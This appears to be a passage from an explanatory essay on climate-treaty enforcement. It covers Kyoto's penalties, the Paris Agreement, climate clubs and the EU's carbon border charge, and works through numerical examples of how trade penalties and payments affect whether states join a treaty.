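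Under the Kyoto Protocol, a state that exceeded its limit by 100 tonnes was supposed to cut an extra 130 tonnes in the next period. But it could demand a looser limit for that period before agreeing to join, or fail to comply again. The penalty rules also weren't legally binding. Canada had promised to bring its emissions to 6% below their 1990 level, but in 2005 they were 25% above it. Canada announced its withdrawal from the treaty in 2011.

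Kyoto also gave some firms an incentive to produce more of a greenhouse gas, HFC-23. Firms in developing countries could earn credits by destroying this gas, which is a by-product of making certain refrigerants. Barrett cites an estimate that they could earn almost twice as much from the credits as from selling the refrigerants. The Montreal Protocol has done more for the climate than Kyoto, because many ozone-destroying chemicals are also greenhouse gases. One study he cites found that by 2007 the protocol had reduced greenhouse-gas emissions by four times as much as Kyoto aimed to.

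Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, each country sets its own target and faces no penalty for missing it. Barrett argues in *Global Consensus on Climate Change Is a Good Start* that enforcement matters even to countries that don't want to free ride, because they may be unwilling to cut emissions without assurance that others will too. Countries can also leave easily, as the United States did in 2020. It rejoined in 2021 and began to withdraw again in 2025.

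### Climate clubs and the EU's border charge

The economist William Nordhaus proposed in 2015 that willing countries form a "climate club". Its members would adopt a common price for carbon emissions and put a tariff on imports from non-members. He calculated that all, some or no countries would join, depending on the carbon price and the tariff. Barrett and Dannenberg object that he assumes non-members have promised not to retaliate, a promise those countries would have good reason to break. They add that his algorithm selects an outcome without showing whether countries would have trouble coordinating on it.

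The EU has a more limited measure, a border charge meant to stop production from moving to places with weaker climate rules. Since 1 January 2026, importers of iron and steel, aluminium, cement, fertilisers, hydrogen and electricity have had to buy certificates for the carbon dioxide released in making them. From 2027, the certificate price will follow the weekly average price of permits in the EU's own carbon market, according to The National Law Review's *Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism (CBAM)* (2026). Firms that import less than 50 tonnes a year of the covered metals, cement and fertilisers are exempt. Barrett distinguishes this kind of charge from a tariff meant to force countries into a treaty, and says the free-rider problem would remain with a border charge alone.

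The charge gives other governments some reason to price carbon. Suppose a foreign firm makes 100 tonnes of steel, releases 2 tonnes of carbon dioxide for each, and sells 10 tonnes of the steel to the EU. If permits cost €80, the importer owes €1,600 (leaving out an adjustment for the free permits that EU producers receive). The EU deducts any carbon price the firm has already paid at home, so the firm's government could collect that money itself. But SteelOrbis' *EU sets rules for deducting third-country carbon costs under CBAM* reports that the deduction applies only if the foreign price also covers goods sold at home. At the same price, the firm would then pay its own government €16,000 on all 100 tonnes, so the incentive is much stronger for countries that sell a large share of their output to the EU. The systems that the EU recognises for this deduction include those of China, India,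 South Korea, Turkey and the United Kingdom.

The firm could instead supply those 10 tonnes from its cleanest plant and change nothing else, a practice known as resource shuffling. Importers may also use an official estimate in place of a product's actual emissions. Mondaq's *Operationalisation And Simplification Of The EU CBAM* (2026) says the estimates for each product and country fill 2,400 pages. Barrett warned in 2008 that calculating the emissions from making individual products would be difficult.

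At the start of December 2026, negotiators for the EU's governments and parliament provisionally agreed to extend the charge to 417 manufactured goods from 2028 and to act against resource shuffling. Both institutions must still formally adopt the deal, according to The Brussels Times' *EU agrees to tighten carbon rules with new taxes on imports*. The Brussels Times' *Iceland, Norway align with EU’s carbon border policy, expanding impact zone* reports that Norway and Iceland will apply the charge at their own borders from January 2027. This enlarges the area that exporters must pay to enter, but it is still far from a global tipping point.

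### Refusing at a price

A state that faces a trade penalty keeps its own aims and can still refuse to join the treaty, which it could not do under a world government. How free it is to refuse depends partly on what it would have had without the treaty. In the example without retaliation, a state that stays out when the other 99 have joined gets 297 from their cuts and loses only 19.8 in trade. That leaves it with about 277, which is less than the 290 it would get by joining but far more than the 0 it would get with no treaty.

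But the treaty harms a state that gains nothing from anyone's cuts, perhaps because its climate is very cold. Joining leaves it 10 worse off than if the treaty had never existed, and staying out leaves it 19.8 worse off, so it joins. Its signature therefore doesn't show that the treaty is good for it. Barrett notes that gradual climate change would create winners as well as losers, while ozone depletion harms every country. This makes a trade penalty harder to justify for climate than it was for ozone.

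Who sets the penalty also matters. Barrett asks who should decide what a country ought to do and how severely others may punish it, and warns that outsiders may answer an unfair penalty with a trade war. The EU sets its border charge without giving exporting countries a vote, though it bases the charge on what its own producers pay. A large country can threaten to retaliate, as the EU did over steel, but a small one usually can't, so the same penalty is harder for it to refuse.

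Payments seem to respect a state's freedom more than penalties do, since a state that turns down the money is no worse off than before. But their effects are hard to separate when a treaty uses both. Suppose a cut would cost one state 30 instead of 10, and bring it the usual 3. It would lose 27 by joining and 19.8 by staying out, so it stays out and accepts the penalty. An offer of 8 would persuade it to join, but it would still be 19 worse off than if it could stay out without a penalty. Without the threat of a penalty, the other states would have to offer more than 27.
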